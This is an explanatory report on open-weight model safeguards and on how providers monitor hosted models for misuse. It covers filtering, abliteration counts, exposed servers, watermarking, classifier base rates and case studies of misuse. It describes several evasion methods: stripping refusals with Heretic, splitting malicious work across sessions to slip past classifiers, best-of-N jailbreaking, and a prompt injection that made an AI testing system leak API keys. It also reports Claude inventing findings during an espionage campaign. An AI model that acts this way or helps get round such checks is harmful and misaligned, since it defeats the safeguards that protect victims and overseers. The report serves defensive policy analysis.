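Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models, which learn from protein sequences. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, which could help somebody design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. This filtering hurt the models' predictions about viral proteins, especially in larger models, and hardly affected their other predictions. Most of the effect came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences, none needed more than about $80 of computing time to recover fully.

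Recovery took more training in larger models, but it is unclear how much it would take at the scale of the best language models. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of the original training needed for recovery grew with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it shrank.

Filtering is also slow to get right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on training data as expensive and error-prone. A developer may learn only at the end of a long training run that its filter missed something, and then have to start again.

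One way round this is to let the model train on dangerous text but confine what it learns. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method in which text labelled as dangerous can change only a dedicated part of the network, which the developer sets to zero after training. Unlabelled dangerous text still tended to change mostly that part, so the method may tolerate labelling mistakes better than a filter. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. A developer could train one model, keep the virology module for vetted laboratories and publish the weights without it, at far less than the cost of training two models.

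### Locking a model to a task or a machine

Other researchers have tried to restrict what a published model can learn later. Tamirisa and colleagues describe an early example from 2023, in which Henderson and colleagues trained a small text model so that others could not easily fine-tune it for a harmful task. Deng and colleagues later extended this approach to small image models. SEAM has a similar aim for chatbots. The developer cannot see the data an attacker will use, so *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) trains the resistance on substitute data in the hope that it carries over.

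All of these methods block particular tasks and leave the rest open. The furniture shop's supplier might prefer a model that can answer questions about deliveries and can't learn anything else. That is much harder to achieve with a general-purpose model, which already knows how to do most of what the supplier would want to rule out. This restriction would also make the weights less useful to honest people, many of whom download a model to adapt it.

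A developer can instead try to control where the model runs. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways of doing this:

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Split deployment | The user's machine runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest | Each new token needs an exchange between the two, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part |
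| Hardware locking | The model runs only on secure machines that the developer has certified | Users need specialised hardware, which smaller organisations may not be able to afford |
| Encrypted weights | The developer publishes the model in encrypted form, and only the developer can encrypt requests so that the model can process them | Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, and modern chatbots have billions |

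Encrypted weights rely on homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with data without decrypting it. The user's machine would do the work, but every request would first go to the developer for encryption, so the developer could refuse to serve a customer who broke the rules. Hardware locking gives a similar kind of control through the machine. The developer decides which machines to certify, and a copy of the file on any other machine should not run. (Secure hardware can also keep a customer's data private from the provider, which is a separate use.)

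These methods give a provider some of the control it would have over a hosted model, but they remove much of what makes open weights attractive. Casper and colleagues do not count them as open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. Encryption and split deployment also rule out working offline. Researchers can't freely inspect weights that are encrypted, missing or sealed inside a machine, and a shop that depends on the developer's permission can't be sure its chatbot will still work next year. If somebody extracts the plain weights even once, these methods no longer protect the model.

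### Releasing a model in stages

Since publishing a model's weights can't be reversed, a developer has good reason to learn as much as possible about the model first. The UK AI Security Institute describes release as a continuum from fully closed to fully open. A developer might begin with a few testers, move to a hosted service for the public, and publish the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. At each stage it can look for unexpected uses, fix faults, or stop. Z.AI followed a version of this plan with GLM-5.3.

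Casper and colleagues see split deployment, hardware locking and encryption mainly as possible steps toward a full release, which makes their drawbacks easier to accept. Users may tolerate slow answers for a few months but would go elsewhere if the answers stayed slow.

A hosted trial shows what people do with a model under the provider's supervision, but it reveals little about what they would do with the weights. To find out, a developer could let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's machines before releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues say the developer would want to leave the training data unrestricted in order to observe realistic misuse, and they argue that malicious users would have little reason to disguise their data if nobody is blocking it. This seems optimistic, because an attacker who expects the weights to be public in three months can wait until then, and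 one who expects misuse to delay the release has a reason to avoid it. Staged release is probably better at finding accidents and unforeseen uses than at exposing attackers who are willing to wait, so it doesn't replace the kind of hostile fine-tuning that OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss.

### Why cyber skills are harder to filter than a narrow science

Filtering training text seems to work best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of that text. O'Brien and colleagues propose this to explain why filtering suppressed hazardous biology, while other researchers had little success using it against toxic language, which requires no specialized knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* likewise suggests that filtering may suit complex harms better than simple ones. A fake delivery notice is an extreme example of a simple harm, because a model that can write a real notice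 already knows enough to write a fake one.

Hacking takes technical knowledge, but that knowledge is hard to filter out of the training data because it is spread through ordinary programming. Someone who writes the furniture shop's order page has to know how a visitor could slip commands into the address box in order to prevent it. Manuals, bug reports and published repairs explain flaws so that programmers can avoid them. Filtering out these texts would make the model worse at programming, and coding is among the most valuable things that developers sell.

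*CyberDualEval* (2026) uses 430 tasks drawn from vulnerable software and divides work on a flaw into three phases. One task concerns a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, that could make a program write data outside the memory set aside for it. In the first phase, the model explains the flaw. In the second, it writes a proof of concept, a small program that triggers a crash to show that the flaw is real. In the third, it writes an exploit, which lets an attacker use the flaw, for example to run commands on somebody else's machine. A defender needs the first phase and usually wants the second, while an attacker needs both and then goes on to the third.

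TAR lowered scores on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions to near chance, with less loss of general knowledge than in biology. However, those questions test recall, whereas gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses such as giving up too early. Developers are working hard to fix such weaknesses in every model because they also hinder legitimate work, and filtering the training text would not stop those fixes from improving hacking too.

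Casper and colleagues still consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive skills. A developer that wanted to remove only the exploits and keep the explanations and proofs of concept would first have to tell them apart across millions of files, and public repositories use the words "PoC" and "exploit" inconsistently.

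## What can be observed of open-weight models after release

A developer can't see the requests that downloaded copies of its model receive, so it has to rely on indirect signs of use, such as download figures, altered copies on public sites, and the text and images that people make with the model. These signs are easy to misread. Download figures don't show how much a model is used, because the furniture shop might download it once and answer ten thousand customers with it, while a programmer's automated test might download it fifty times a day without ever sending it a request. Even if the developer learned that the shop's copy had written ten thousand messages, it wouldn't know whether any of them was a scam.

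### Downloads and altered copies

Hugging Face publishes download counts for the models it hosts. *The ATOM Report* (2026) relies mainly on these counts to measure how widely people adopt open language models. It also counts derivatives, using a tag in which uploaders name the model they started from. The two figures are good at showing which model families people prefer and build on. But uploaders can leave out the tag or fill it in wrongly, and neither figure covers privately shared files. A gated download adds a record of who obtained the model, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a study of laws on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery.

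The tag doesn't show whether the maker of a derivative removed its refusals, so researchers have to search for such models. The most detailed count is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, looked through the accounts of known producers, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement.

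Other counts have used different methods. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, used its own method to identify uncensored models across all of Hugging Face. For *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper searched the site for two words. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story, gives the number of models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration, gave his own figures in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times story from May 2026.

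| Source | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Original models with their refusals removed, January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of such models, same period | 8,164 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Models judged uncensored, out of more than 700,000 | 11,598 |
| Casper | Search results for "uncensored" or "abliterated", late 2025 | About 7,000 |
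| WXXI News | Models listed as abliterated, 2026 | Over 6,000 |
| Weidmann | Models made with Heretic | Over 3,500 |

The totals depend heavily on definitions. The most-downloaded "uncensored" model in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, with 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had refusal training to remove. Weidmann's figure is also hard to reconcile with data from 10a Labs, which imply only about 800 original models made with Heretic by early March. He may be counting later uploads or repackaged copies. Models labeled "uncensored" also do not always comply with requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

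Growth in the number of models is easier to establish than the total. NPR's figure was about 600 in 2024, a tenth of the present figure. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original models per month before Heretic came out in late 2025 and about 338 per month afterwards.

Weidmann also told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models made with Heretic 13 million times, or about 3,700 times per model. That figure would include repeat and automated downloads, and he has an interest in showing that his tool is popular. It suggests wide interest but can't be used to work out how many people used the models or how many crimes involved them.

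The newspaper also tested some altered models with Alice, an AI security company. A version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading chlorine gas in a crowded room and wrote code to steal credit card details. The newspaper used Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, which is good evidence that the method no longer requires an expert. The tests are weaker evidence of danger, since the article doesn't report how many questions the testers asked or whether the answers would have worked. Alice also sells safety testing, so it benefits from concern about such models.

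### Servers left open to the internet

Internet scans can show where some people run open-weight models. Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own machine, normally accepts requests only from that machine. However, some common ways of installing it open it to the whole internet, and it has no built-in password check, so a scanner can find the server and retrieve a list of its models.

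Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, searched the internet for Ollama servers almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses over the year, but only 10,473 on the first day and 16,059 on the last. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. The total probably overstates the number of servers, since a machine that changes its address counts more than once.

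SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint survey with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 hosts running open-weight models over 293 days, and a core of 23,000 produced most of the activity (The Hacker News, January 2026). Nearly half the hosts allowed tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other systems. According to TechInformed, at least 201 hosts used standard system prompts that remove or weaken safety instructions. That is about 0.1% of the total, but the researchers could read the system prompts on only some hosts, and a model that has already lost its refusals doesn't need such a prompt.

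Xu and colleagues sent no prompts and could see which models people had installed, but not what people asked them. The most common was a 271-megabyte version of SmolLM2, which would be little help to a serious criminal. Scans also miss servers behind firewalls, where a careful criminal would put one, so the results represent careless owners better than dangerous ones.

The scans offer some evidence on whether people install fixes. Xu and colleagues looked at addresses running versions of Ollama with known security flaws. At most 2.9% of them had moved to a fixed version by the end of the study, though many others had disappeared. These flaws were in the program rather than in a model, but a developer that publishes corrected weights should probably not expect a much better response.

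An open server also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for misuse. If the furniture shop left its server open, a stranger could use it to write scam emails, and an investigator who traced the emails would find the shop.

### Marks in the output and in the weights

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that identifies the model. One common method for text uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves and makes the model slightly favour one half, often called green. The division changes from word to word, so readers don't notice it. A detector that has the key counts the green words. Ordinary text should be about half green, and the detector measures how far a text of n words departs from that:

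z = (green words − n/2) ÷ (√n / 2)

If 130 words of a 200-word email are green, z is about 4.2, a score that ordinary text would almost never reach by chance. If 13 words of a 20-word delivery notice are green, the proportion is the same, but z is only about 1.3. Roughly one ordinary notice in eight would have at least that many green words. The method therefore works badly on the short messages that a fraudster is likely to send.

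The provider of a hosted model adds the watermark on its own machines, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model can skip that step. A developer can instead train the watermark into the weights, though Tse and colleagues note that people can remove it by fine-tuning the model or editing the weights. For image models, Mai and colleagues describe the evidence on whether fine-tuning removes a watermark as mixed. A watermark that survives identifies the model, not the person who used it, and the developer can't check images or messages that never become public.

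A fingerprint identifies the model itself, including altered copies. A developer might train its model to give an odd answer to a secret question, then put that question to a chatbot it suspects is a copy. Researchers can also compare the answers or internal states of two models to judge whether one derives from the other. Such a test could show which developer's model a harmful derivative came from, even if the uploader had left out the tag. Mai and colleagues report that one group of methods, which uses specially designed inputs, has proved unreliable and easy to evade. Newer methods look more promising, but it is unclear how well they withstand deliberate evasion.

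An investigator needs access to a model to check its fingerprint, so fingerprinting can't find a copy on a private laptop. A fingerprint also shows only where a model came from, not how it is used, so a furniture shop's chatbot and a fraudster's might share the same one.

### Reports of misuse

Incident reports start from a harm, so they don't require guessing from download counts how a model is used. But the harm is often hard to trace to a model. Someone who loses money to a fake delivery notice can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

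Much of the evidence about language models is therefore anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted an AI model's help with scam calls. Neither account shows that an attack or a scam followed. Cisco Talos, a security research group, has more direct evidence. Its researchers watched an attacker abandon a model that refused and switch to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

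Published software gives some idea of what people plan to do. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or malware. The rest could serve good or bad ends. These figures again depend on unchecked sorting by a language model, and a published application may never have been used to commit a crime.

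Tse and colleagues suggest that developers can also infer how people misuse downloaded models from abuse of comparable hosted ones. If fraudsters keep asking a hosted model for fake delivery notices in a new style, others are probably asking downloaded models for the same thing. But the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to avoid hosted models. If the attacker Cisco Talos watched had started with a hosted model, the provider would have seen some refused requests and then nothing, and might have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

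### Sexual imagery made without consent

The harm from modified open models is best documented for sexual images of real people made without their consent, and for images of child sexual abuse. The images are themselves the harm, so documenting it does not require showing that somebody later acted on them. The images also circulate, and hotlines and police look for them.

Mai and colleagues explain that a person can alter an image model for this purpose by training a LoRA add-on from a few pictures on an ordinary computer. One study they cite found 35,000 variants on public sites that could produce such images of particular people. Casper reports that, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, offenders still prefer open models because they work offline and leave few opportunities for moderation or detection.

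The scale is harder to establish. Mai and colleagues report the foundation's finding that AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse rose by 26,385% between 2024 and 2025. The count almost certainly began near zero for the percentage to be that high, and it can include only videos the foundation knew about. According to another report they cite, websites for "nudifying" pictures of real people attract over 40 million visitors a month. That figure doesn't measure the number of victims, and some of these sites may use closed models. People who share such images rarely disclose how they made them, so the case against open models depends more on the foundation's observations and the add-ons than on tracing individual images.

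Researchers can track which add-ons appear on public sites, their advertised functions and the base models they use. A watermark that survives in an image on a seized computer can help police distinguish someone who made the image from someone who only downloaded it. But developers can't see images that people make in private, and public traces disappear when offenders move to private forums or messaging channels.

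Monitoring public sites for celebrities' names would also miss many victims. Mai and colleagues cite a study of nudified images on the forum 4chan in which 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The studies may not be directly comparable, but the large difference suggests that offenders increasingly target people they know.

### Who else could act

Hosting platforms are in the best position to act because most people can use altered models only if they are easy to find. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, and these stay up when the original is removed. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies, so acting against the busiest accounts would probably be more disruptive than removing originals, though others could take over because much of the copying is automated. One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, has since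 disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of its models remain elsewhere. Weidmann told NPR he is working to keep Heretic available if platforms remove abliterated models.

Platforms also have reasons to be careful about what they ban. NPR notes that police may use models without refusals to simulate terrorist attacks, and security researchers have uses for them too. GitHub told the Financial Times that it doesn't ban source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value.

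There is a stronger case for removing models built to produce abusive images, but platforms need a way to recognise them without generating the images. Mai and colleagues describe two:

- A platform can feed random noise through an image model with the add-on attached, record the model's internal activity, and have a classifier compare it with that of known abusive add-ons.
- It can measure how accurately the model reconstructs pictures of things it shouldn't have learned. Unusually small errors suggest that somebody trained it on similar pictures.

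These methods detect kinds of content rather than particular victims. Platforms match known abusive pictures by their digital fingerprints, but they have no equivalent for models. If a woman suspects that an add-on produces nude images of her, running the add-on to check would create more of them. Researchers also struggle to test their detectors, because they can't lawfully collect abuse images. A UK law passed in 2026 allows the government to authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce such material, but the scheme isn't yet running.

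Cloud companies could help with exposed servers by scanning their own networks and warning customers whose servers are open. The ten largest providers in Xu and colleagues' survey accounted for about 47% of all observations, weighted by how long each address stayed visible. Xu and colleagues doubt that a single round of warnings would achieve much, because the addresses change quickly, and also recommend safer default settings. Neither measure would affect somebody who deliberately runs a private server for fraud.

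Application stores can remove nudifying apps, which reach people who would never install a model themselves. But these apps use ordinary editing techniques, such as filling in part of a picture, so a store can't identify them by their features alone. In one study cited by Mai and colleagues, 70% of 155 face-swapping services complied with requests for nude images. A store could run the same test with pictures of consenting adults before accepting an app. This would not stop websites, which don't need a store's approval, or people who run the models themselves.

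## How providers monitor hosted models

The provider of a hosted model can search users' requests for signs of misuse instead of guessing from download counts. CBS News partly credits this oversight for Anthropic's discovery in 2026 that scientists were using its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons.

No provider's staff could read every conversation, so software sets aside almost all of them as harmless and passes the rest to a small number of people, who decide whether to act.

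### Accounts, identity and logs

Monitoring starts with account details, which a provider can check without reading conversations. It can compare the email address, payment card and internet address behind a new account with those of accounts it has banned, which means keeping some details of banned accounts after closing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an account opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used. The account's logins came through proxies (relay servers that hide where a user is) that a banned group of fake accounts had also used.

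Anthropic can also require proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Skilled criminals can pass such checks. In one scheme Anthropic describes, a criminal lured people to a copy of a verification page, which relayed their details to the real one. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the criminal took over the verified session. Anthropic doesn't mention AI providers as targets of the scheme, but it could work on any service with a similar check.

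The provider then stores what the account sends and receives. OpenAI calls these records abuse monitoring logs, and they can include prompts, answers and the labels that classifiers attach to them. If the furniture shop runs its chatbot through OpenAI's API (the programming interface for developers), OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic lists its retention periods in two help pages, *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses and *How long do you store my data?* for individuals. Google stores prompts and answers from its Gemini API for longer than either company's API default.

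| Service | Ordinary prompts and answers | Longer storage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days | If the law requires it, or if OpenAI reasonably needs it to protect its services or other people |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Flagged text for up to 2 years, and classifier scores for up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, consumer apps | Removed within 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Flagged text for up to 2 years, and classifier scores for up to 7 years |
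| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | Not specified in the default |

Anthropic can keep a conversation's scores for longer than its text, so a reviewer might see that a three-year-old conversation seemed dangerous but be unable to read it.

For models on its cloud service that it designates as "Google Frontier Models", Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment. If classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, Google may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days.

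Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider stores no prompts or answers after processing a request, with narrow exceptions. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for their own users' conduct. It still keeps an image for manual review if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse. It can withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic requires 30 days of storage by default for its most capable models.

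### Automated labels and rare misuse

Classifiers can label a conversation while the model is answering or afterwards from the log. They are fast and use little compute, but serious misuse is so rare that even an accurate classifier's flags are mostly false alarms.

Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The share of flagged conversations that are really harmful is:

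(harmful × catch rate) ÷ (harmful × catch rate + harmless × false-flag rate)

= 90 ÷ (90 + 100,000), or about 0.09%

Only about one flagged conversation in 1,100 is harmful. Catching every harmful conversation would hardly improve this figure, because it would add just ten true flags, compared with about 100,000 false ones. Reducing the false-flag rate would help much more, but even a rate of 0.01% would produce about 10,000 false flags. These rates are invented, but a false-flag rate of 0.1% is not especially pessimistic, since Anthropic's best weapons classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic in the trial described earlier.

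If the provider banned every flagged account, it would cut off the customers behind about 100,000 innocent conversations to stop 90 harmful ones. The furniture shop might lose access because a customer asked its chatbot whether a wood preservative was toxic to cats. Having people read every flagged conversation instead, at ten minutes each, would take nearly 17,000 hours.

A second check makes the work manageable. Suppose a larger model rereads each flagged conversation and keeps the flag on 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

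| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Kept after the second check | 81 | About 1,000 | 7.5% |

People could now read the remaining cases in about 180 hours. They would still find that 12 out of 13 were harmless, so the second check doesn't justify automatic bans. The process has also missed 19 of the 100 harmful conversations, which reviewing the remaining cases can't recover.

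The second check needs the content of the conversation because the label contains too little information. Rerunning the same classifier on the same text would give the same result, so a better check needs a stronger model, the rest of the conversation or the account's other activity. A fast automated check can use some of this before the provider deletes anything, as Anthropic's two-stage weapons filter does while the model is writing. But a human reviewer might not reach the case for several days, and comparing a conversation with earlier ones is possible only if the provider has kept them. Without stored content, the provider would have about 100,000 labels and little means of telling which 90 mattered.

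The calculation also assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both react to the word "toxic", the second will keep far more than 1% of the first check's false flags.

### Grouping conversations and linking accounts

Besides running classifiers that look for predefined kinds of misuse, providers can use summarising tools to find patterns that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a model to extract a few features from each conversation, such as its topic. It then groups similar conversations, briefly describes each group and arranges the groups into broader categories. Analysts can browse the descriptions without reading the conversations, but Clio still needs the conversation text to produce them.

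Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed coordinated abuse. A tool like this might also flag fifty new accounts asking for nearly identical delivery notices. It is much less suited to finding one dangerous person, because it leaves out very small groups to protect privacy and can place a lone conversation in a large group of ordinary ones. It would probably miss the 100 harmful conversations in the calculation unless they resembled each other.

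Linking means starting from a suspicious account or request and looking for others connected to it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which somebody sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. The series is obvious to anyone who has the stored requests, even though each version might look like an isolated attempt.

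Users can hide whole projects, as well as repeated prompts, by splitting them across sessions. Anthropic found that an Iranian user had spread the development of surveillance software across 16 organisations registered on its service, each with one operator. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user later divided the work into smaller sessions.

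Fraud by a China-based studio was even harder to detect by checking single conversations. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people, but advertised the service as fully human. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no individual exchange revealed how the studio made money from the deception. A reviewer had to know about the apps as well as the conversations to recognise the fraud.

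Providers can link accounts through shared proxies, payment details and similar prompts. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against the whole group. This requires records from the whole operation, which may have lasted longer than the default 30-day retention period. Older records may be missing unless something flagged the accounts earlier.

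Linked accounts can be used for different purposes. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small Russian team that was developing software for armed drones, but eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. The company banned "accounts associated with the actors" but didn't specify whether that included all nine.

### Human review and its consequences

A reviewer can weigh context that a classifier lacks, such as whether a customer is a known security company. Anthropic says its staff can't by default read retained conversations from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access.

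Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and its staff need a manager's approval and a secure workstation to read flagged prompts. For services based in the European Economic Area, those staff work there. Google's reviewers can confirm or correct a classifier's label under written guidelines, which helps the company find the classifier's errors. However, Google's standard terms for some large cloud customers don't give it the right to human review for its frontier models.

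If the reviewer finds a violation, the provider can warn the customer, suspend the account or close it. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. This nearly eightfold increase isn't a reliable measure of growth in harmful use, because the total includes accounts that broke rules on where people may use Claude, and one reseller can create thousands of accounts. Anthropic may also have become better at finding accounts that break its rules.

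Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals. That figure can't be used as an error rate for all bans, because most banned users didn't appeal. Some of them had presumably broken the rules or lost only a fake account, but others may not have thought an appeal worth the trouble. To handle an appeal fairly, the provider must keep the evidence until it has decided the case.

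Providers report some findings to outside authorities. In the same period, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse reports. Software that matches files against the digital fingerprints of known abuse images produced 12,614 of them. Matching avoids most of the base-rate problem because it detects copies of particular files instead of judging intent, but no equivalent list of fingerprints exists for fraudulent delivery notices.

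Bans also help providers improve their monitoring. After one cybercrime case, Anthropic (2025) built a classifier for that kind of activity and gave technical details to the authorities. But closing accounts does little to stop an organisation that can open more. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fake accounts that it says the Chinese company Alibaba used to collect Claude's answers for training its own models. The traffic soon moved to other accounts.

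### What providers have found, and how late

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest early case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

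The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into tasks that looked legitimate by themselves, such as scanning a network or trying passwords. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps. At its busiest, the operation made several requests per second.

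Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. This suggests that monitoring can catch a harmful task whose individual steps look harmless, but also that a slower attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer. Once alerted, the company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It hasn't published the date the attacks began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. Claude also hindered the attackers by inventing findings, including passwords that didn't work, but providers can't rely on such errors as a safeguard.

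The 2026 report covers many more cases, and several had gone on for weeks before Anthropic stopped them.

| Case | What the users did | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked espionage, 2025 | Used Claude to attack about 30 organisations | A handful of break-ins |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Ran further attacks with a victim's stolen API key | About three weeks of use |
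| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Developed guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test firing, which apparently failed |
| Dating apps run by a China-based studio | Passed off AI personas as real people | At least 25,000 people had talked to the personas in two weeks |
| Bird flu research outside the US | Planned experiments and analysed data | Several weeks and thousands of messages |

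The Yemeni case shows that a ban may achieve little once a project is well advanced. Anthropic blocked many of the engineers' requests, but they hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions. By the time Anthropic closed their accounts, they had a simulation toolkit that could run without Claude.

The bird flu research was one of five cases in biology that Anthropic published in September 2026. In another, a classifier blocked a request in May for help with a grant application. The application proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research could help develop vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute.

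The investigation uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform disguised its users' location and reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, so the content of their requests could not be reviewed later. The blocked application would normally have gone through that platform too, so it may have been discovered only because somebody used a different route that day.

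Anthropic banned the accounts it had found and worked with partners to close the relay networks, but the operator returned within days. Within weeks the platform's developer was using consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of that code because the developer presented the job as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

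The bird flu researcher used only Anthropic's weakest current models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block that kind of work. Anthropic judged the models' help to be mostly clerical. In a case involving the virus family that includes smallpox, a reseller's customer got Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal was to weaken the virus.

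The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins that might be made into medicines or weapons. Anthropic's classifiers let most of this work through by design, because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, not for the research. The scientists might have been able to continue if they had worked in a country that Anthropic serves.

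These cases are evidence that researchers with possible military connections want access to Claude and will disguise themselves to get it, but not that anyone was building a weapon. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. Anthropic also withheld the names of institutions and most technical details, which protects people who may be innocent but prevents outsiders from checking its conclusions.

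Threat reports include only misuse that the provider detected and chose to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. The nearest to a systematic count is Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search could cover only activity that Anthropic had linked to those institutions.

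A lack of reported cases is equally hard to interpret. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the reported misuse involved Fable or Mythos models. Strong safeguards may explain this, and Anthropic saw users move to weaker models. But Fable 5 came out in June 2026, after most of the reporting period had passed, and the report would not include misuse by an attacker careful enough to avoid detection.

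Anthropic also has a stake in its findings, which support its policies on data storage and identity checks and include some accusations against its competitors. Other companies occasionally corroborate the findings, as Microsoft did in a separate report on a hotel Wi-Fi attack that Anthropic also investigated, but most of the evidence exists only in Anthropic's own logs.

### Checking the customer before lifting a safeguard

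A vetted-access programme checks an organisation's identity and purpose, then lets it use abilities that the provider blocks for other customers. Anthropic has two such programmes for Mythos, one in cybersecurity and one in the life sciences. Anthropic concluded from its toxin cases that vetted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology abilities, because classifiers can't reliably identify a user's intentions in such technical work.

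Knowing the customer helps with monitoring too. If a vaccine laboratory suddenly asks about releasing a virus into the air, a reviewer can compare the request with the laboratory's stated purpose and call someone who should be able to explain it. With an anonymous account, the reviewer has to guess why the user is asking. These customers are also few enough that a provider can check them more closely than it could check 100 million conversations.

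Vetting is better at establishing who someone is than what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so they would have given a vetting team honest but misleading answers. Vetting also can't guarantee that an approved organisation will keep its account secure.

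Criminals already try to reach restricted models through organisations with special access. A Russian-speaking group hid malicious instructions in material processed by an AI company's automated testing system, which caused the system to reveal its API keys. The group then used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It never reached the model, but each new partner in a vetted programme is another possible target.

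### Where the provider cannot see

A thief using a stolen API key appears to the provider as the key's owner, who is billed for the attack. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. A sudden, noticeable change in an account's behaviour can still reveal a thief, but only if the provider has a record of what is normal for that account.

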